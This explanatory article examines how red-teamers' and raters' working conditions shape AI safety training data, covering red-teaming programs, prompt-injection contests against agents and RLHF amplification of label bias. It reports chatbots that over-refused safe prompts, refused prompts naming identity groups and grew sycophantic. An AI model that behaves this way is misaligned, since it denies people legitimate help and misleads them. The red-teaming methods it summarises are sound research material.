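# How instructions, quotas, rater demographics and fatigue shape the human data used to train AI models for safety

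## How people produce the data used in safety training

Companies that build AI chatbots first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour so that it answers helpfully and declines harmful requests, such as a request for help with poisoning someone. Safety training is the part of that adjustment that deals with harm. Some of the data for it comes from people who work as red-teamers, raters or both. Red-teamers try to make the model produce harmful output so that the developer can find and fix its weaknesses. Raters, whom many research papers call annotators, judge whether an answer is safe, how bad it is, or which of two answers is better.

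*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy in those games during the Cold War. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

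A model trained on human judgements picks up their flaws. Following a single item through the process is the easiest way to see how this can happen.

### From the instructions to the trained model

The work starts with written instructions. OpenAI's instructions to red-teamers may describe the model and its existing safeguards, list the priority risk areas, and explain the testing interface and how to record results. Ahmad and colleagues write that when the company wants to explore unknown risks, it often keeps the instructions open-ended and lets red-teamers test as they choose. More structured campaigns start with fixed subject areas and assumptions about who might harm whom.

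In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods and found that practice varied greatly. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed many categories of harm with criteria for each. The time available ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

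Suppose the instructions list discrimination as a risk area. The red-teamer writes an adversarial prompt, a message meant to draw a harmful answer from the model, such as a request for a rental advertisement that will put off families with children. If the model refuses, the red-teamer may try again. The red-teamer then documents the finding. In OpenAI's campaigns, the record commonly includes the prompt, the answer, a category, a risk rating, and notes explaining the rating.

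Next a rater, sometimes the same person, reads the exchange and gives it a harm label. The right label can be hard to choose. The model may have opened with a warning about discrimination and then written the advertisement anyway, or the wording may be mild, and a rater who does not know US housing law may see nothing wrong with it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Several had seen answers that began with a refusal and then complied, and answers in which only a fragment was harmful. Some dangerous-sounding instructions turned out to be fictional and would not have worked. One interviewee could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research.

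A single "harmful" label on an exchange doesn't show whether the request or the response was harmful. To reduce this ambiguity, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data vendor Scale AI, recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, and agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The reasoning is sound, though the vendor is describing its own method.

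If the rater chose between two answers, the choice helps train a preference model (also called a reward model), which learns from many such comparisons to score answers roughly as raters would. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the rater marked an answer safe or unsafe, the label can help train a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful.

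The prompt can also become a test. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company checks findings against its policies, decides whether it needs new ones, and turns good-quality data into automated evaluations for later models. One misunderstanding about what counts as discrimination can therefore affect the chatbot, its filter, and the test that should have exposed the mistake.

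### Who does the work

According to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), red teams draw on contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users. Differences in these people's circumstances affect the data they produce.

Crowdworkers pick up small tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Locating Risk*, a 2025 paper on the people who design such tasks, notes that the platforms keep work cheap and fast by giving workers minimal context and little or no training. The instructions may therefore be a crowdworker's only guidance.

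Vendors' contractors now work at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises figures that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms, an average of some 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model, whereas a rater in the narrow sense only scores a fixed set of answers. Red-teaming made up only part of this traffic, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

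Employees have more security and usually more technical knowledge. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Many have little training in languages, law or history, which testing for some harms requires, so developers turn to outside experts. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms. Over 2,000 volunteers also tested large models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023.

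Demand for expertise is likely to grow. OpenAI observed in 2024 that as models become more capable, people need to know more to judge the risks of their answers. Outside safety work, start-ups already pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports.

### What AI systems now do

AI systems have taken over much of the prompt writing, at least in published research. Of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 described automated methods and 38 described manual ones. These counts don't directly measure what developers do internally, but developers' own documents also suggest a shift towards automation. In the method that OpenAI described in 2024, one model brainstorms examples of bad behaviour and another learns to provoke that behaviour. The second model is rewarded for succeeding and for making attempts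 that differ from past ones. The output is used for both safety training and evaluation. *AutoRed* (2025) describes a system that writes adversarial prompts without any starting set of harmful instructions. Its developers used it to build two test sets, of 820 and 6,342 prompts, and report that training on such prompts improves a model's safety.

Models also do much of the rating. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, and only eight reported any human evaluation in their projects, although most interviewees considered human judgement more trustworthy. One had run a competition that produced more than 2 million interactions, far too many to hire people to read. Most of the interviewees were academics, so the figure of eight in 22 may not apply to companies.

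Data described as human may also include AI output. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts, and that several contractors lost their jobs for taking such shortcuts.

When models generate the data, people still write the instructions. The framework *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a model to generate test prompts and instructs it to phrase requests directly, without role-play or hypothetical framing, in one to three sentences and under 500 characters. Its developers chose this format because real users type concise requests. But if the model follows these instructions, the resulting set will contain no long conversations and no requests with a concealed purpose, however many prompts the model writes.

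### Prompts and labels go wrong in different ways

The process yields a set of prompts and a set of labels, and either can be poor while the other is good.

Prompts need to cover the range of possible harms, and the size of a dataset is a bad guide to how well it does this. One interviewee of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had used BeaverTails, a public dataset with more than 100 listed harmful actions, and found that most were rewordings of one another. Another found the same redundancy in AdvBench, a second popular dataset. That interviewee had also sampled mostly prompts about illegal activity, judging fake news about celebrities to be less severe. The choice was defensible, but it reflects one researcher's ranking of harms, which anyone who reuses the data inherits.

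Poor coverage can make a model look safe. Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw an answer a judge rates harmful. A rate of 1% on a set with no prompts about housing discrimination does not measure how the model handles that topic.

A label is valid if it correctly records the harm it is meant to record. Inter-rater agreement is whether different raters give the same label. Validity matters more but is harder to check, because many harms have no known correct labels to compare against. One researcher in the interview study removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell who was right. Papers report agreement largely because checking it requires only a second rater.

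Raw agreement is misleading, since two people who label at random will often coincide. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. For example, two raters might label the same 100 answers and agree on 80, with each calling half the answers harmful and half harmless. By chance, both would say "harmful" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both would say "harmless" another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

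The correction matters most when harmful answers are rare. If each rater flags only 10 of the 100 answers as harmful, and they never flag the same one, they still agree on the 80 answers that neither flagged. Raw agreement is 80%, as in the previous case, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

### Shared bias and random error

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several per item and take the majority. This works well against random error. If each of three raters errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two err on the same item, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five raters, the probability falls below 1%.

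The calculation depends on the word "independently". If the instructions leave out a category of harm and the raters follow them, all three miss every case in it, and so would thirty. Take 1,000 harmful answers, of which 50 belong to a category that the instructions omit, and let raters miss 10% of the rest at random:

| Raters per answer | Missed through random error | Missed because of the omission | Total missed |
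|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| 3 | 27 | 50 | 77 |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | 58 |

Each additional rater reduces the total by less, and the total never drops below 50. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, doesn't reveal the problem, because raters who all follow the same incomplete instructions agree with one another about the omitted cases. The flaw can even make the dataset look more reliable. High agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that the raters' mistakes have separate causes.

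The same flaw can be harder to detect in the set of prompts. Feffer and colleagues write that instructions "implicitly bound the harms an exercise can surface". If nobody writes a prompt about a given harm, raters see no answers about it, so their disagreement can't reveal the omission.

An AI judge that labels a whole dataset applies its blind spots to all of it, and running the same model three times does not create three independent raters. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who combined three different automated evaluators for roughly this reason. Combining evaluators helps to the extent that they make errors on different items, which is doubtful where their developers used the same datasets and definitions of harm.

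### Four conditions of the work and the evidence on them

Instructions, quotas and pay (including time limits per item), who the raters are, and repeated exposure to disturbing material can each introduce either sort of error. A tight quota might cause scattered careless mistakes, or it might push every red-teamer towards the same easy attack. Raters from one country may share a blind spot. Long exposure may bring fatigue (a decline in attention or care) or desensitisation (a weaker reaction to harmful material), and either could shift labels gradually without anyone deciding to change the standard. Several kinds of evidence bear on these effects. Developers' reports describe real programs, but the developers choose what to disclose. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in a smaller and shorter task than the real job. Statistical studies of raters show which groups label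 differently, but less easily why. Psychological measurements record how the material affects people, but not how it affects their labels. Testimony can reveal conditions that companies keep confidential, but not how common they are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, collects US data workers' accounts of unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. Direct research on red-teamers is scarce. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that few if any studies in their field had examined red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice, so some of the evidence has to come from related work such as labelling hate speech and moderating social media.

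## What published red-teaming programs show about their own data

Few developers have described a red-teaming program in enough detail for an outsider to connect the working conditions with the resulting data. The best documented program ran from November 2021 to June 2022, when Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its experimental chatbots. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the instructions, pay rates, welfare measures and a dataset of 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the report is still useful because the people who ran the program also wrote down what they thought had gone wrong.

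### How Anthropic's 2022 program worked

Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States as red-teamers, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. For each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan and then talked to a randomly assigned model. At every turn the interface showed two possible answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to catch bad behaviour. It also produced comparisons for training a preference model, although picking the worse of two bad answers doesn't supply an example of a good one. After about four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task.

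Anthropic told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a brief list of example topics. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Ganguli and colleagues considered harm complex and subjective, so they did not define "harmful" and left each worker to decide what it meant. These instructions are among the most open-ended in the 228 exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

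Leaving "harm" undefined avoids giving all the workers the same flawed definition, but the dataset's working definition is then whatever the workers happened to choose, weighted by how much work each of them did.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that a worker could finish at least two tasks an hour and so earn $15 to $19, which met California's minimum wage of $15. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Because Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task, they could raise their hourly income by rushing through conversations, which the freelancers could not.

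### Fifty people wrote most of the attacks

About 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks (roughly 31,170, or 623 each). The other 274 wrote about 28 each, so a prolific worker's habits count for some 22 times as much in the dataset as an occasional worker's.

A standard formula expresses this kind of concentration as an effective number of contributors:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

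Each p is one person's share of the attacks. If all 324 workers had written the same amount, the formula would give 324. Here the 50 prolific workers each have a share of about 0.8 / 50 = 0.016, and the others each have about 0.2 / 274 = 0.00073. The squares add up to 50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² ≈ 0.01295, and 1 / 0.01295 is about 77. The dataset's authorship is therefore no more varied than if 77 people had contributed equally. The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation assumes the 50 wrote equal amounts, and any differences among them would reduce it.

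Ganguli and colleagues noticed the concentration and checked whether it had distorted their main results, which concerned how hard different models were to attack. They reanalysed the results with a statistical model that accounts for each worker's skill, and the conclusions held. This supports the comparison between models, but a statistical adjustment can't supply topics that nobody tried, and it doesn't address the effect on training. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted the one model whose conversations Anthropic used to train its preference model. If authorship was as concentrated there as in the whole set, the preference model learned largely from the judgements of a few dozen people. The published data include an anonymous number for each worker, so anyone who reuses the data can cap the number of attacks per person.

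The demographics of those few dozen people are unknown. Anthropic sent out a demographic survey, and 115 of the 324 workers answered it. Of these, 94 identified as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic or Latino. None was under 25. About two-thirds had a college degree, roughly double the share in the US population. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not link the answers to the attacks. All of the 50 most prolific workers might have answered, or none. The survey is therefore a poor guide to whose views the dataset contains.

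### Templates and missing topics

Some workers mass-produced attacks by writing one sentence that asked for an insult, leaving two blanks in it, and filling the blanks differently each time. Ganguli and colleagues call these attacks low-quality and redundant, and they blame the payment scheme, since workers on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time. This explanation is plausible because workers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation whether or not it revealed anything new, and thinking of a new approach was the slowest part of the job.

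Other attacks are missing altogether. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, so red-teamers could have asked for malicious software, but none did. The instructions did not mention code. Ganguli and colleagues write that they could have included it but "erred on the side of being less prescriptive" to encourage creativity, and that they do not know where the right balance lies. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff also found a class of successful role-play attacks that does not appear in the published data, so asking for creativity did not lead the 324 red-teamers to explore everything the staff could think of.

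Anthropic had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks by topic to see what the workers had explored. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse came up much less often. Reviewers tagged many attacks as "Other", which suggests that a fixed list of harms would also have missed some. Ganguli and colleagues would like to give workers a list of harms for some of the work and let them choose their own topics for the rest.

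Concern for workers' welfare may explain part of this pattern. Anthropic encouraged red-teamers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk and did not require any particular topic. This policy is humane, but in an open-ended program it also seems likely to steer people away from the most disturbing harms. A developer who adopts it would need another source of data on those harms, such as specialists who have agreed to work on them.

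Workers who did attempt technical harms could not always judge the results. Some asked for instructions for making explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The workers still had to pick the more harmful of two answers, and could easily choose a fluent recipe that would never work over a terse one that would. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers flag attacks that need expert evaluation.

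### How far people agreed on success

Red-teamers may well be biased when they rate their own attacks, so Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had three reviewers check a sample of 500 attacks on each of two models. The reviewers read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the same scale from 0 to 4. Agreement among the four raters (the original red-teamer and the three reviewers) was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success.

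The first figure is low partly because of the scale. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4, so raters who agree that an attack worked can still lower the score by disagreeing about how well it worked. The yes-or-no figure is more informative, but it is still not high. Red-teamers reported success in about 35% of attacks. If raters say yes that often, chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%, so two raters would disagree on nearly one attack in four.

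Leaving out the original red-teamer raised the yes-or-no figure again, to 0.55. Red-teamers knew what they had been aiming for and had a personal stake in the verdict, so they unsurprisingly differed from people who only read the transcript. Without a definition of harm, some of the disagreement may not be error, since two reviewers can correctly apply different standards.

### How Anthropic looked after the reviewers

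Anthropic considered reviewing harmful conversations riskier than writing them, because reviewers read what other people had written. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed trust and safety professionals and adopted much of their advice. All workers received specific warnings about the content and suggestions to take breaks and limit their exposure. Anthropic gave the review task only to Upwork freelancers, with whom it had a closer relationship. These freelancers shared a Slack channel with the research staff and could preview a transcript and skip it.

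The professionals also recommended paying workers for their time, because strict quotas add stress to work that is already stressful. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers and paid them at least $20 an hour. The red-teamers on Mechanical Turk were still paid per task, which Ganguli and colleagues blame for the templates. Paying them for their time might have improved the data as well as reducing their stress.

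Anthropic also surveyed the reviewers on how the work made them feel. It received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, who rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Average ratings were low for negative feelings (0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile) and higher for positive ones such as attentive (1.73) and active (1.33). Several reviewers added that the tasks were fun.

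The survey shows no sign of acute distress, but it is weak evidence that the work was harmless. Answering was optional, responses were sporadic, the same few people answered repeatedly, and anyone who disliked the work could stop. Reviewers also reported their feelings to the company that paid them, through a questionnaire its researchers posted in the shared channel. Even the highest average fell below the midpoint of the scale, so "enjoyed the task" is a generous reading. The option to skip transcripts may also have skewed the data. If reviewers used it on the worst ones, those were the least likely to be labeled.

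### Facebook's earlier dataset

Anthropic modelled parts of its task on a smaller program at Facebook, now Meta. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a set of 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) includes it among the datasets for a research competition on dialogue systems.

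Each conversation ran to 14 turns. The worker tagged every reply from the bot as safe or unsafe, and estimated how much of the population would consider each unsafe reply unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels. Facebook was asking workers to guess other people's judgement, whereas Anthropic asked for their own. The workers were all English speakers in the United States, and Facebook built its test set from examples on which several checkers agreed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a procedure may miss what offends minority groups.

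The attacks were cruder than Anthropic's. In more than 42% of the conversations, the human wrote at least three messages that were unsafe or inappropriately probing. Most of the offensive language consisted of hate speech, personal attacks, and insults without profanity. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of safe ones, so workers who wanted offensive replies had good reason to be abusive. As a result, the dataset has many abusive users and fewer polite ones who lead a chatbot into trouble. Ganguli and colleagues, who had told their workers to avoid obvious profanity, say that their own attacks look more diverse. They did not measure this, and they attribute at least part of the difference to having collected more data.

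A still earlier Facebook project tried to build in variety. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked workers to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would mistake for harmless ones. Half the time, workers got a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,365 that included commuting, bowling and Gouda cheese. They scored points for fooling the classifier, but the points did not affect their pay, and bonuses went to people who made a good effort. In theory, this removes much of the reason to repeat a trick that works, while keeping some of the motivation of a game.

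### Prize competitions pay for success

Public competitions use the opposite incentive, paying for attacks that succeed. Recent ones have mostly targeted AI agents, models that can use tools such as an email account or an online shop. Many of the attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants could win money for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of a later contest on the same platform, with $40,000 in prizes. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes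 a program in which 127 remote workers in the United States received base pay plus a share in bounties for successful attacks, usually $510 for each combination of model and task.

| Program | People | Attempts | What earned money | Who chose the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Mostly finishing five conversations | The red-teamer |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Number of successes, speed, being first | The organisers (44 scenarios) |
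| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | Prizes from a $40,000 pool | The organisers (41 scenarios) |
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 | About 22,800 | Base pay plus bounties for success | The organisers (19 task types) |

The prize pool came to about 10 cents per attempt in the 2025 contest and 15 cents in the later one, compared with at least $1.50 per conversation in Anthropic's program. Participants whose attacks fail do most of the work in these competitions, and they do it unpaid.

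Paying for success also rewards persistence. In *IH-Challenge*, red-teamers made an average of 33 attempts per task against a standard model and 52 against a version with extra safety training, although they succeeded on 36% of tasks with the first and only 12% with the second. Under a fixed fee per conversation, each further attempt would have lowered their rate of pay.

In all three competitions the organisers specified the harm in advance, so participants chose only the method. This removes most of the disagreement over what counts as harm. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and an AI judge usually scored whether its final answer revealed the attack. Anthropic has moved in the same direction since 2022. In the protocol from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests the filters around Anthropic's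 models, red-teamers get eight set questions and a model grades the answers against a rubric. Such data are much easier to label consistently, but they cover only the harms the organisers listed. In one contest, 1.8 million attempts covered only 44 scenarios.

Zou and colleagues also found templates, in the form of groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked on several models and scenarios with minimal changes. In the later contest, the largest group contained 63 successful attacks, which together succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five groups each came entirely from one person.

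This kind of reuse is more valuable than the fill-in-the-blank insults on Mechanical Turk, because a text that defeats nine models exposes a shared weakness that developers need to know about. For training or measurement, however, 63 near-copies are closer to one finding than to 63. The organisers removed exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, but this left in any copy with a word changed. They also built a benchmark from the contest, with at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario so that the easiest targets would not dominate it.

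The contest was also about as concentrated as Anthropic's program. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, which is equivalent to at most 64 equal contributors by the same formula as before. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influence the results. This matters beyond one paper because Gray Swan now repeats the contest and developers use it to evaluate new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026.

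Prize rules can shape the attacks that people submit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. To encourage innovation, the organisers let competitors take the prize from one another by finding a shorter prompt. This rule would probably yield unusually short prompts, though real attackers have no reason to care about length. Access to a model can also be an incentive. When Anthropic counted the red-teaming queries for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it left out users whose queries the filters rarely refused, because those users might have joined the bounty program to use the model for something else.

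### Why the causes remain inferences

Anthropic assigned models to workers at random, which makes its comparison between models sound, but it did not randomize working conditions. Every red-teamer had the same open-ended instruction, and pay differed only between two platforms whose workers may have differed in other ways. The competitions didn't randomize working conditions either, since each had a single set of rules.

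The missing attacks on code could be due to the instructions, but Ganguli and colleagues also suggest that more expert red-teamers might have thought of them unprompted. Payment per task probably encouraged templates, but templates were also common where pay depended on success, so payment per task can't be the only cause. A few people did most of the work under both payment schemes, so the concentration may have less to do with how they were paid than with their freedom to do as much or as little as they liked. Testing these explanations would require randomly assigning similar workers different instructions, pay or limits on how much they could do, which none of these programs did.

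## How flaws in labels reach the trained model

Repetitive attacks and doubtful ratings matter only if they change how the finished chatbot behaves. Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into something the chatbot does almost every time.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Developers fit a preference model's scores, written r, so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the standard formula for an early Anthropic chatbot:

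P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the score difference that matches any observed preference:

rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose two answers to a question about painkillers are equally accurate, but only answer A tells the user to see a doctor. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the preference model will score it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

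In training the chatbot to score highly, the developer usually adds a penalty of weight b for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model gives each answer with its old probability multiplied by exp(r / b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, this means:

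new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((rA − rB) / b)

With b = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A chatbot that used to give answer A half the time now gives it about 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the other answer. A 55–45 split among raters would still push the chatbot to 88%. The result also depends on how often the starting model gave answer A:

| Share of A before training | After training with b = 1 | After training with b = 0.1 |
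|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A chatbot that starts at 50% reproduces the raters' split only when b is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and links it to the drift penalty.

The 60% in this example is a share of labels rather than people. Roughly 20 of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each. If five of them always chose the answer with the warning and everyone else split evenly, 60% of the labels would favor that answer.

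### Random errors mostly wash out

The same arithmetic can help the developer. If 60% of raters recognise the better answer, the trained chatbot may give it 98% of the time. Random mistakes narrow the gap between scores but rarely reverse it. Suppose 90% of raters reject a harmful answer, and someone replaces half of the labels with coin flips. Then 70% of the labels still reject it, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but the harmful answer still scores lower. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which randomising half of the training labels reduced a preference model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only moderately, from 84.3% to 75.7%.

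Errors that raters share don't cancel out in training, just as a majority vote doesn't remove them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stress at work could bias most raters in the same direction. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data yet.

A skew in the labels matters most when it changes which answer the majority prefers, because training then pushes the chatbot in the opposite direction from the one it would have taken without the skew. The majority can depend on which raters are counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

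### What limits the amplification

The calculation assumes that the preference model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that the two answers differ in only one respect, and that training continues until it reaches the ideal solution. Developers usually stop training well before that point. Bai and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.001, low enough that, in theory, the chatbot would give the favoured answer almost every time. They thought a penalty this small might be unnecessary, so the amount of training presumably limited how far the chatbot shifted towards that answer.

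A behaviour that the starting model never shows can't grow, as the last row of the table illustrates. Strong dislikes can also outweigh mild preferences. If raters lean 60–40 towards warnings in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99% reject an absurd warning in the tenth, the average gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so warnings lose on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models for a related bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers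 had the higher average score and fell on the others, which were the majority. The researchers did not trace the scores back to particular raters, and they studied agreement rather than refusals.

### What happened when Anthropic asked for the worse answer

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons through two tasks. Workers on the helpfulness task asked the chatbot for help and chose the more helpful answer. Red-teamers chose the more harmful one, as in the program Ganguli and colleagues described. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness task and 42,000 from red-teaming.

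Early on, many of the chatbots trained on this data gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A flat refusal scores well on harmlessness, and the chatbot only has to recognise a harmful request to give one. A more skilled reply, which the researchers nicknamed "hostage negotiation", would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it. But workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the chatbot had no examples of such a reply to learn from.

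The opposite instruction had caused a different problem. In early versions of the task, Anthropic asked red-teamers to pick the less harmful answer, which sometimes confused them while they were trying to provoke harm and led to errors. Having different people provoke the harm and pick the answers might avoid this conflict. Anthropic instead reduced the model's overcaution by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Its diagnosis is plausible, but this remedy left the labels unchanged, so it did not test whether the later instruction had caused the overcaution.

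An outside audit of the same data gives a better idea of what the chatbots had learned from. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined about 4,200 conversations that ended in the answer recorded as less harmful. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5%, the chatbot had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been rated less harmful only because the alternative was worse. Only one reader classified each conversation, so these percentages are approximate.

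Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused about 0.1% of safe prompts and under 2% of unsafe ones. After training on the full dataset, they refused 16% to 34% of safe prompts and 44% to 63% of unsafe ones. Good harmlessness data would also make a model more cautious, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bad labels. The wording of the answers is stronger evidence, because the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's outputs, up from 0.1%, and some of the apologies were for not understanding the question. The model had apparently learned from the incompetent replies as well as the cautious ones.

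The red-teamers' choice of topics also affected the trained models. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming data than in the helpfulness data. One trained model refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American", but only 20% of those containing "older". When the researchers repeated the training without conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% in one model and from 26% to 21% in another, but did not fall in the third. This suggests that some models had learned to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger. Better labels on the same prompts might not have prevented this.

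### Correct labels for the wrong question

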